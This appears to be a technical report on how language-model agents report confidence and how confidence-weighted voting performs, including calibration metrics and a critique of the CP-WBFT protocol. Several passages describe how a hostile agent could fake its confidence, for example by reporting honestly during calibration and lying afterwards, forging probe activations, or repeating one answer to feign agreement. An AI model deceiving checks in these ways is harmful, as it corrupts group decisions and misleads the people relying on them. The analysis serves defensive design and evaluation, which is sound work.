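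Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor that estimates, before the model answers a question, whether it knows the answer. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the question appeared in the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. The ideal output for the octahedron question is therefore 0.7, even if the agent then answers 18. Training this predictor takes more compute than training an ordinary probe because it involves fine-tuning the whole model.

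The table compares the scores for one agent that replies "12". The values for the stated percentage, P(True) and the probe are invented, and the others follow from the example's probabilities.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Confidence | Log-odds weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage | Text | One answer | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | One answer | 0.42 | −0.32 |
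| P(True) | Token probabilities | One answer and a short check | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Agreement among samples | Text | About ten answers | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Semantic density (length-corrected) | Token probabilities | Four to ten extra answers | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Hidden-state probe | Activations | One answer, after training | 0.75 | 1.10 |

Under the yes/no formula, two of these scores would count the agent's correct vote as a vote against its own answer. So a group can't mix methods without first converting the scores to a common scale.

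### Whether 0.9 means the same from every model

Even when agents produce their scores by the same method, 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Scores are easiest to compare between copies of one model, because the copies share a tendency to be too confident or too cautious, but they also need the same prompt and settings. Tian and colleagues found that calibration could change drastically depending on whether a model stated its probability with its answer or in a separate turn.

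Sampling agreement depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, this raises the share of replies containing 12 from 70% to 91%, although the model has no new information.

A shared scale can be useful even if it is wrong. If every agent's log-odds are too large by the same factor, both sides' totals on a yes/no question with equally likely options grow by that factor, and the same answer wins. But if only one model's log-odds are too large, its agents gain influence relative to the others.

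Models use the confidence scale differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models the same 200 questions and the same request for a confidence percentage. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were mostly near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range and was underconfident in all four categories. A stated 90% from Flash-Lite was therefore probably weaker evidence of a correct answer than a stated 90% from Opus.

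Token probabilities have the same problem. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026), a study of language models that don't write strictly from left to right, notes that comparing these probabilities directly can favour an overconfident model. It instead averages each candidate's score across all the models, which gave better results than using only the source model's score. *RACER* (2026), a study of choosing between models, uses a single model to score all the answers. Both methods put the scores on a common scale, but the answering agent no longer supplies its own confidence.

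*Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) is the broadest test of uncorrected scores. It covers models that take both images and text, in 20 mixed groups and four groups that each had three samples from a single model. For each question, Smith and Ferrie chose the response with the best score, and they tried 34 ways of computing that score. On most of the datasets they examined closely, at least one score let the group beat its best member. But which score worked depended on the group, the dataset and the prompt, and a group could do worse than its best member.

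These results make uncorrected scores look somewhat better than they are, because nobody knows in advance which of the 34 will work. Choosing the highest score also requires a less accurate scale than adding up weights does, since only the top position matters.

Recalibration can bring different models closer to a common scale. Temperature scaling, a standard method, uses labelled questions to find one correction factor β per model. On a yes/no question it multiplies the log-odds by β:

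$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\beta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected one model's overconfident token probabilities with a temperature of 2.5, which corresponds to β = 0.4. The same correction would reduce a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76 and its weight from 2.94 to 1.18. For the correction to remain valid, the labelled questions used for calibration have to resemble those the group will face later, and the agent has to behave the same way on both. An adversarial agent can violate the second condition by reporting honestly during calibration and lying afterwards.

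### Which scores another agent can check

A remote agent can report any confidence score, and other agents can't tell from the message whether its model produced the score or a hostile operator made it up. Another agent could ask its own copy of the model the same question, but a different score wouldn't prove that the first was made up, because stated confidence can vary between runs and prompts.

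Token probabilities are no harder to fake if the sender includes them in its message. They become evidence when the receiver computes them. If the receiver has the model's weights, it can run the question and the received answer through the model and get the probability of every token in the answer in one pass. It can compute P(True) in a similar way. The receiver must write the prompt itself, because a prompt from the sender could state that the answer is 18 and so make 18 very probable. For a closed model, the receiver would need the provider to score the text or sign a record of the original run, and would have to trust the provider.

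Anyone who can query an agent can measure how often its answers agree. In Knowlton and colleagues' system, a central manager agent takes four extra samples for each worker's response and computes entropy and density from them, so the worker doesn't report a score that it could falsify. But a hostile remote agent could give the same answer, such as "18", every time, which would give it perfect agreement and an entropy of zero. The samples show a model's uncertainty only if whoever draws them also controls the model and its prompt.

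A sender that knows the probe's weights w can also forge activations. It can push the score arbitrarily close to 1 by sending a large enough vector in the direction of w. To prevent this, the receiver has to run the sender's model on the text and apply the probe to the resulting activations itself. Running a different model would give the receiver another assessment of the answer, but wouldn't show whether the sender's reported confidence was genuine.

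## How well LLM confidence tracks correctness

Rerunning the sender's model may confirm that it produced a confidence score of 0.95, but not that it is right on 95% of the questions where it gives that score. Researchers check this by comparing a model's confidence scores with its accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A states 0.95 for its six correct answers and 0.85 for its four wrong ones. Model B states 0.6 for all ten. Model A is badly calibrated, because it is never right when it states 0.85, but its confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which six answers are right.

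*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, we sort the n answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. If bin b holds n_b answers with average confidence c_b, and a share a_b of them is correct, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|c_b-a_b|$$

Model A has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, and Model B has an ECE of 0. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, the result depends on the choice of bins. Errors in opposite directions cancel when they fall into the same bin.

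Discrimination requires a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

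The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If we group answers that have the same confidence, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first part penalizes poor calibration. The second is zero only if the answers at each confidence level are all right or all wrong. Model A's score comes entirely from the first part and Model B's entirely from the second.

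| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A: 0.95 when right, 0.85 when wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Model B: always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Model B looks better on two of the three measures, but Model A's confidence is more useful. Anyone who notices the pattern can correct Model A's confidence by replacing 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0, whereas no relabelling can help Model B. The Brier score also depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 98% of the time and always states 0.98 gets an excellent score of 0.02 with no discrimination.

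### What each voting rule needs

Suppose five agents that report confidence as Model A does answer a yes/no question, and two are correct. Summing their confidences gives the wrong answer, by 2.55 to 1.90. Summing log-odds gives the right answer, by 5.89 to 5.20, but would fail with one correct agent and two incorrect ones, by 2.94 to 3.47. Choosing the answer with the highest single confidence or the highest average confidence works in both cases. Five agents that report confidence as Model B does would all get the same weight, so both sums would reduce to a majority vote and the other two rules would end in a tie.

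The rules therefore depend on different properties of a confidence score and tolerate different errors. The last column of the table lists the errors that do no harm on a yes/no question if all agents share them.

| Rule | What it needs | Shared distortion that leaves the winner unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of log-odds | Calibration | Multiplying all log-odds by one positive factor |
| Sum of confidences | Confidence levels in the right proportion | Multiplying all confidences by one positive factor |
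| Highest average confidence | Differences in the right proportion | The same, or adding a constant to all confidences |
| Highest single confidence | Correct ranking of the agents | Any change that keeps the order |

The log-odds rule is the only one of the four with a proof of optimality, and it asks the most of the scores.

### Stated confidence since 2022

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Training on human feedback then became standard for chat models, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that it distorts a model's internal probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the percentages stated by models trained this way were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). In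 the same year, Xiong and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of the final token less informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with calibrated token probabilities. Token probabilities ranked answers better throughout in models without explicit reasoning, but stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons across four reasoning models. Even so, stated confidence tracked how firmly a model had settled on an answer more closely than whether the answer was correct. In confidence-weighted voting, an agent firmly committed to a wrong answer would therefore get a heavy vote.

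In a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, 15 models answered 200 four-option questions. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

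Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, despite being a new model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

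Some widely quoted figures on confident errors are not enough to judge calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents built on models from six laboratories. The agents had stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%, though the share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. To judge calibration, we would also need to know how many right answers came with the same confidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident mistakes. If it states a confidence of 0.9 for 1,000 answers, about 100 of them should be wrong. High confidence in wrong answers is still a problem for a voting protocol, since a confidence of 0.8 already gives a wrong vote a log-odds weight of 1.39.

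### Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers have published calibration errors for more than 50 models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They used a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root of the average. Large gaps therefore count for more, and Model A's error would be 54% instead of 37%.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported calibration errors between 73% and 89% for eight models at its launch in January 2025, when none of them answered more than 13.4% of the questions correctly. By autumn 2026, the top accuracy on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard was 54.8%, and most of the leading models had calibration errors between 38% and 57%.

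| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (at launch) | 2.7% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (at launch, text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high effort (at launch, text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| Second-ranked model, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |
| Top-ranked model, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |

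The launch figures probably overstate how miscalibrated these models were in general, because of how the organisers chose the questions. A question went forward only if several frontier models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than guessing. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions to which it assigns 0.9 confidence. If we keep only the ones it got wrong, its confidence will still be 0.9 but its accuracy will be zero, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look very overconfident. The effect should be weaker for later models, which were not used to select the questions.

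Faulty answer keys also add to measured calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed items and tested Gemini 3 Pro on the original and corrected versions. On the full set, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised items alone, the calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. So some of the apparent overconfidence came from flawed items, but most of it remained after they were corrected.

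The fall in error since launch is also weak evidence that confidence reports have improved. A model's error falls if its accuracy rises while it keeps stating the same high confidence. A model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy that stated 97% confidence for every answer would also have an error of about 51%. The second-ranked model does better, with the same accuracy and an error of only 20%.

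A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34%, far lower than its predecessors. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100, and the error was 36%, not significantly worse. o3 had spread its scores over the whole range, which lowers the error on a hard test, but its accuracy showed no clear relation to its confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the more extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of zero.

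### Difficulty and unfamiliar subjects

Confidence falls on harder questions, but by much less than accuracy. Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 dropped from 96% on GSM8k to 8% on HLE, while its average confidence dropped only from 100% to 93%. o3 was underconfident on GSM8k, with 97% accuracy and 84% confidence, but overconfident on HLE, with 20% accuracy and 55% confidence.

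Unsolved mathematics is harder still. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with the outcomes. The model solved nine (10.3%), but its average stated probability was 61.7%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved six of the 26 conjectures it rated at 0.7 or higher, and only three of the other 61. This is a real example of Model A's problem, though the AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes.

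Unfamiliar material doesn't always lead to overconfidence. One category in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test consists of questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models recognised that they were guessing and stated about 25%, even though they guessed right more often than that. By contrast, the questions on which Flash-Lite was so overconfident included requests for a specific word from a well-known book, where a plausible answer is easy to produce. (OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 family refused many of the book questions, mostly on copyright grounds. Because refusals counted as guesses, some apparent caution there was really a matter of policy.)

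People's confidence seems to track correctness better than models' confidence does. *GRACE* (2025) used quiz questions that reveal their clues one by one, and compared how readily human teams and models committed to an answer. Even the strongest models were less confident than people when right and more confident when wrong. As more clues appeared, people who knew the answer became more likely to commit to it, while models became less likely. The models included GPT-4, so newer ones may do better.

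### Long agent tasks

Agents that search, use tools or act in an environment can go wrong at many points before they answer. Lin and colleagues measured how this affects confidence by asking agents at every step for the probability that they would eventually succeed. Two models had up to six steps to answer each of the same 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. Two other models had up to 50 steps for each simulated household task in ALFWorld. The gaps in the table are the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

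| Task and model | Success rate | ECE | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident as a task went on, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 reports. The ECE hides much of this increase for the two Qwen models, because early underconfidence partly offsets late overconfidence. Overconfidence probably grows because the agents don't treat a long run as a sign of likely failure. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded on 77% of the questions it finished in three steps and on 13% of those that took all six.

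On ALFWorld, the number of steps an agent had taken predicted success far better than the agent's own stated probability. Step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for their stated probabilities. Llama's figure is well below 0.5, which means it tended to state higher probabilities for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. Its average stated probability rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, when most of the remaining runs were heading for failure. On HotpotQA, however, Gemini's stated probabilities ranked its runs better than step count did. Lin and colleagues caution against generalising from these few configurations.

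Which confidence an agent sends to its peers also matters. On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about individual steps but overconfident about the whole task. A protocol could try to avoid the overconfidence by multiplying the step confidences, but small errors then compound. If an agent states 0.9 for each of four independent steps and is right 75% of the time, the product is 0.66, while the true chance of getting all four right is 0.32. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found ECEs of 0.16 to 0.20 for individual steps, but 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain when they multiplied the step confidences.

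### Rescaling on labelled data

A group that has labelled questions can use them to correct its agents' confidence scores before using the scores. Temperature scaling does this with one factor per model. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at about that level, while ensuring that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one.

Lin and colleagues applied a correction to the stated probabilities, fitting it on different runs from those they scored. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the AUROC stayed at 0.59. The overconfidence at late steps barely changed, since one correction for all steps can only remove the average error.

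Llama's result on ALFWorld shows why a low ECE can be misleading. Rescaling reduced Llama's ECE from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by giving nearly every report the same value, about 0.11, as in Model B. Llama had tended to score its failed runs higher than its successful ones, and the correction was not allowed to reverse that order, so a nearly constant value was the best it could do. Under the log-odds rule, such a correction would at least stop a bad agent from dominating the vote, but it would not help the group decide when to listen to that agent.

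A confidence correction fitted on one task may not work on another, depending on how the tasks differ. Han and colleagues report that o3-mini stated about 100% confidence on GSM8k and was right 96% of the time. On the text questions in HLE, it stated 96% on average and was right 13% of the time. Rescaling uses only the stated confidence, so a correction fitted on GSM8k would leave the HLE answers far too confident, and one fitted on HLE would lower the confidence of correct GSM8k answers. For o3, the two tasks require corrections in opposite directions.

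Confidence estimates should improve when they use more information than the model's stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of whether a model knows the answer, and it partly generalized to new tasks but was less well calibrated on them. Lin and colleagues point to Holistic Trajectory Calibration (2026), which estimates success from features of an agent's entire run. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks, including transfer to new domains, and Lin and colleagues accept that it can be both calibrated and discriminating across benchmarks.

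### Training for calibrated confidence

The other remedy is to change the model. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model only for a correct answer, so it has no reason to report its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), add a Brier penalty. With y = 1 for a correct answer, y = 0 for a wrong one and stated confidence c, the reward is

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

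If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1−c)² − (1−p)c². Its derivative with respect to c is 2(p−c), so the best confidence to report is c = p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, p, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

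Damani and colleagues report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained a model with a reward for justified confidence, applied after the reasoning was complete. After training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. An analysis of its activations suggested that the information behind these confidence reports was present before training, and that the model had learned to express it more reliably.

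This makes training more promising than rescaling, which cannot improve the ranking. But agents from different developers may not all have had such training, and one well-trained model among several overconfident ones would lose influence because its accurate confidence scores would be lower than theirs.

### Comparing agents on the same question

Nearly all of these results compare one model's confidence across different questions. A weighted vote compares different agents' confidence on the same question, and confidence that tracks correctness in the first case may not do so in the second.

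The three agents in the earlier example are right on 95% of the questions in half of the topics and 55% in the other half, and they report these accuracies as their confidence. When each agent's strong topics were independent of the others', log-odds weighting raised the group's accuracy from 84.4% to 91.0%. If all three agents are strong on the same topics, each is as well calibrated as before and has the same AUROC, 0.77. But all three now report the same confidence on any given question, so their votes have equal weight, and the group is right 78.4% of the time with or without weighting.

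We can tell these groups apart by taking only the questions on which the agents disagree, pairing each agent that was right with one that was wrong, and measuring how often the right one had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The result is 0.77 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. Copies of one model may well resemble the second group, since the same questions tend to be hard for all of them.

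Agents built on different models have more varied knowledge, but their confidence scales also differ. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA results, Gemini's average stated probability at early steps was about 0.96 and Qwen's was about 0.56 on the same 300 questions. Agents reporting these averages would get log-odds weights of 3.2 and 0.2, whereas the models' actual success rates of 72% and 66% would justify weights of 0.9 and 0.7. One Gemini agent would therefore outvote a dozen Qwen agents, even though its success rate is only six percentage points higher.

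There is much less direct evidence on comparing confidence between agents than on confidence in single models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave all their models the same questions but mainly reported averages for each model. Smith and Ferrie came closer to a direct comparison by testing 34 scores in groups that had to choose among responses to the same question, but no single score worked for every group and dataset. Experiments with weighted votes provide indirect evidence, because a gain over majority voting may only mean that the better model reports higher confidence on every question. Fixed weights based on each agent's average accuracy would capture that gain without any confidence reports, so a fair test requires confidence weighting to beat those weights as well as majority voting.

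## CP-WBFT, a protocol that weights agents by confidence

Zheng and colleagues built confidence weighting into a complete protocol, CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). They released the paper in November 2025, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Their main claim is that seven agents can reach 100% accuracy when six of them are Byzantine, a fault rate of 85.7%. This result depends heavily on how the six Byzantine agents behaved and how the researchers chose the questions.

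### The pilot study

The researchers began with a pilot that used no confidence scores. One agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and six "malicious" agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. They answered ten grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K and ten questions from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. The agents then read their neighbours' answers over several rounds and could revise their own.

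*Agent accuracy* is the share of all the agents' answers that are right. If seven agents each answer ten questions, it is the share of those 70 answers that are right. *Group accuracy* is the share of questions on which the group's final answer is right.

Agent accuracy rose from 62.9% to 81.4% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 74.3% on XSTest when every agent was connected to every other. In a star network, accuracy on XSTest rose from 34.3% to 94.3% with the strong agent at the hub, but only from 22.9% to 34.3% with a weak one there.

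For comparison, the researchers used "traditional agents", which never changed the answers they were given. Groups of seven traditional agents failed once more than two or three were malicious. Zheng and colleagues concluded that LLM agents are more reliable because they are more sceptical of wrong messages. But a malicious traditional agent was wrong every time, whereas the weak LLM agents were often right on their own, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from scepticism.

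### Two ways to get the confidence score

CP-WBFT adds a confidence score to each answer. The *prompt-level probe* asks the agent for an answer and a confidence score between 0.00 and 1.00. The prompt describes five bands, from "very uncertain" below 0.2 to "very high confidence" above 0.8. Software then extracts the score from the reply.

The *hidden-level probe* is a hidden-state probe, which the researchers tested on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

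1. The model writes its answer, and software records the activations of one chosen layer at every token. Each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. The software averages these vectors over the answer.
3. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, reduces the average to 256 numbers. The software then rescales each number to a common spread.
4. Logistic regression, fitted on labelled answers, turns the 256 numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1.

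Each model and task has its own probe. The GSM8K probes use layer 12 of Llama 3.1 and layer 16 of Llama 3. For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset covered in the paper's appendix, the probe is a small neural network instead of logistic regression.

Averaging over the whole answer worked better than using a single token. On GSM8K, the Llama 3.1 probe correctly classified 85.3% of answers as right or wrong with the average, 84.2% with the last token of the answer, and 71.3% with the last token of the question. For Llama 3, the figures were 84.3%, 73.0% and 61.7%. With averaging, the probes for both models had an AUROC of about 0.91 or 0.92, so their scores separated right from wrong math answers well.

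The scores were not quite probabilities, because the training gave right and wrong answers equal total weight even when one kind was more common. A score of 0.5 therefore means that an answer has the model's average chance of being right, not an even chance. This weighting doesn't change the ranking of one model's answers, but it shifts the scores of models with different accuracies by different amounts.

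### From scores to a group answer

The protocol has two stages. First, each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident. Then the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties. If A_r is the set of agents that support answer r after the first stage, and c_i is agent i's final confidence, the group returns

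$$R=\arg\max_r\left(\frac{1}{|A_r|}\sum_{i\in A_r}c_i,\;|A_r|\right)$$

The conference version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), follows one GSM8K question through the protocol. David and Dasha each go on nine carnival rides. David buys a $30 bracelet that covers all nine, while Dasha needs two $2 tickets per ride. The question is how much David saves. Dasha pays 9 × 2 × $2 = $36, so he saves $6.

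Six agents run on Llama 3 and answer 18, which happens to be the number of tickets Dasha needs. The hidden-level probe gives each of them a confidence of 0.005. The seventh runs on Llama 3.1 and answers 6, with a confidence of 0.656. When a Llama 3 agent receives this answer, it compares 0.656 with its own 0.005 and switches to 6. In the second stage, the researchers compare an average of 0.656 for the answer 6 with an average of 0.005 for the answer 18, and the group returns 6. (Their calculation still counts six supporters for 18, although on a complete graph all six would already have switched.)

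A simple majority would have returned 18 by six votes to one. But all four weighted rules discussed earlier would have returned 6, because the six wrong answers had a combined confidence of only 0.03. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer the average to the other rules.

In the paper's other example, averaging and summing the confidences give different results. Two agents answer 1 with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third answers 2 with 0.80. Answer 2 wins on average confidence, by 0.80 to 0.50, but answer 1 would win on total confidence, by 1.00 to 0.80.

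On a complete graph, the averaging hardly matters. Every agent can see the most confident agent's answer, and if each adopts the most confident answer it sees, they all finish with the same one, so CP-WBFT reduces to the highest-single-confidence rule. The results fit this description, since final agent accuracy equals group accuracy in all three seven-agent tests of stated confidence on a complete graph, as it must when all agents finish with the same answer.

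### Results with seven and fifteen agents

The main test again used ten questions per task, seven agents and several topologies. To test stated confidence, the researchers kept the pilot's models and questions. To test the hidden-level probe, they used one Llama 3.1 agent, six Llama 3 agents and a different set of questions. The table gives agent accuracy before and after the protocol.

| Topology | GSM8K, stated confidence | XSTest, stated confidence | Either task, hidden-level probe |
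| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete graph | 70.0% → 90.0% | 25.7% → 30.0% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Star, strong hub | 61.4% → 100% | 21.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Random graph | 64.3% → 91.4% | 24.3% → 22.9% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Layered graph | 65.7% → 78.6% | 30.0% → 35.7% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Tree | 58.6% → 72.9% | 20.0% → 8.6% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Chain | 70.0% → 81.4% | 31.4% → 31.4% | 14.3% → 42.9% |
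| Star, weak hub | 67.1% → 68.6% | 17.1% → 4.3% | 14.3% → 28.6% |

Weighting agents by their stated confidence raised accuracy on GSM8K in every topology, though barely in the star with a weak hub. On XSTest it lowered accuracy in three of the seven topologies, including the star with a weak hub, where correct answers fell from 12 to 3 out of 70. With the hidden-level probe, group accuracy was 100% in every case, even where most agents kept the wrong answer.

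The researchers repeated the test with 15 agents, 14 of them weak. On the complete graph, stated confidence raised agent accuracy from 52.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 19.3% to 40.0% on XSTest. It slightly lowered accuracy in the tree on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 60.7%, and in both the tree and the random graph on XSTest. With the hidden-level probe, the complete graph went from 6.7% to 100% on both tasks.

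The pilot used the same questions and models without confidence scores, so it partly tests whether the scores caused the gains. On GSM8K, group accuracy was between 70% and 90% in the pilot and between 90% and 100% with stated confidence. On XSTest, final agent accuracy was lower with confidence in all seven topologies. On the complete graph, it was 74.3% in the pilot, where agents read and reconsidered one another's answers, and 30.0% with confidence, where they were told to follow the most confident neighbour. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the pilot had several rounds of exchange and API models vary from run to run.

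A majority vote over the same initial answers would have been a better baseline, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one. If seven agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right 87% of the time. CP-WBFT reached 90% from the same starting accuracy, so voting alone could account for much of its gain on GSM8K.

In one case, the published figures show that a majority vote would have beaten the protocol's final step. On CommonsenseQA, in the star with the strong agent at the hub, agent accuracy rose from 37.1% to 77.1%, which is 54 right answers out of 70 (seven agents on ten questions). A question can contribute at most seven right answers if the majority is right and at most three if it isn't. The majority must therefore have been right on at least six questions. The group's answer was right on only five, so the highest-average rule overturned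 a correct majority on at least one question.

Ten questions are also very few. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random, getting all ten right would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Repeating the same ten questions on seven topologies adds little evidence, because the agents' initial answers and scores hardly depend on their neighbours.

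### What the 85.7% fault rate means

In the terms used here, the six Byzantine agents in CP-WBFT's test are faulty rather than adversarial. They received the same "helpful assistant" prompts as the strong agent, with no instruction to mislead the group. They solved the problem as well as they could and reported their confidence honestly. The attack strategies in the paper's appendix vary only where the weaker models are placed, for example at the hub of a star or the root of a tree. Huang's *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tests more direct interference by inserting mistakes into agents' responses.

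In the GSM8K test with stated confidence, as in the pilot, the weak agents were faulty less than half the time. The seven agents on the complete graph initially gave 49 right answers. The strong agent gave at most ten of these, so the six weak agents gave at least 39 right answers out of 60, or 65%.

The hidden-level test, by contrast, started at 14.3% accuracy, or one in seven, for every task and topology, and at one in fifteen in the larger groups. These figures would result if the Llama 3.1 agent was right and every Llama 3 agent was wrong on every question. Zheng and colleagues confirm in a caption that they chose the CommonsenseQA questions this way, and they describe the other two sets as problems that create a clear gap between the models.

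Llama 3 was nearly as accurate as Llama 3.1 overall. The reported accuracy, precision and recall of the GSM8K probes imply that Llama 3.1 was right on about 43% of the full test set and Llama 3 on about 41%, a difference of 34 questions out of 1,319. Llama 3, the "Byzantine" model, therefore probably solved many problems that Llama 3.1, the "honest" one, got wrong, but the test of CP-WBFT included none of them.

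This choice of questions makes 100% easy to reach. A rule that always follows Llama 3.1 would score 100% without using confidence scores, as would a rule that always picks the less popular answer, although the second rule would do very badly in most groups. To show that the probe was responsible, the test would also need questions on which the six agents are right and the seventh is wrong.

The six agents probably contributed only one opinion. They were copies of one model, with the same random seed and a temperature of 0.1 or zero, and in the carnival example all six gave the same answer with the same confidence. Adding eight more copies to make a group of 15 would then raise the nominal fault rate from 85.7% to 93.3% without making the task harder. In both groups, the protocol chooses between one answer from Llama 3.1 and one from Llama 3, using one score for each.

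The differences between topologies have an equally simple explanation. If the right answer travels one step and every neighbour adopts it, a strong agent with k neighbours in a group of n produces a final agent accuracy of

$$\frac{1+k}{n}$$

In a chain, an agent that isn't at the end has two neighbours, which gives 3/7, or 42.9%. An agent on the edge of a star has one, which gives 2/7, or 28.6%, and an agent in a complete graph has six, which gives 100%. These match the reported figures exactly, and the 57.1% in the other topologies corresponds to three neighbours. The hidden-level results therefore show where the strong agent sat, but nothing more about how topology affects consensus.

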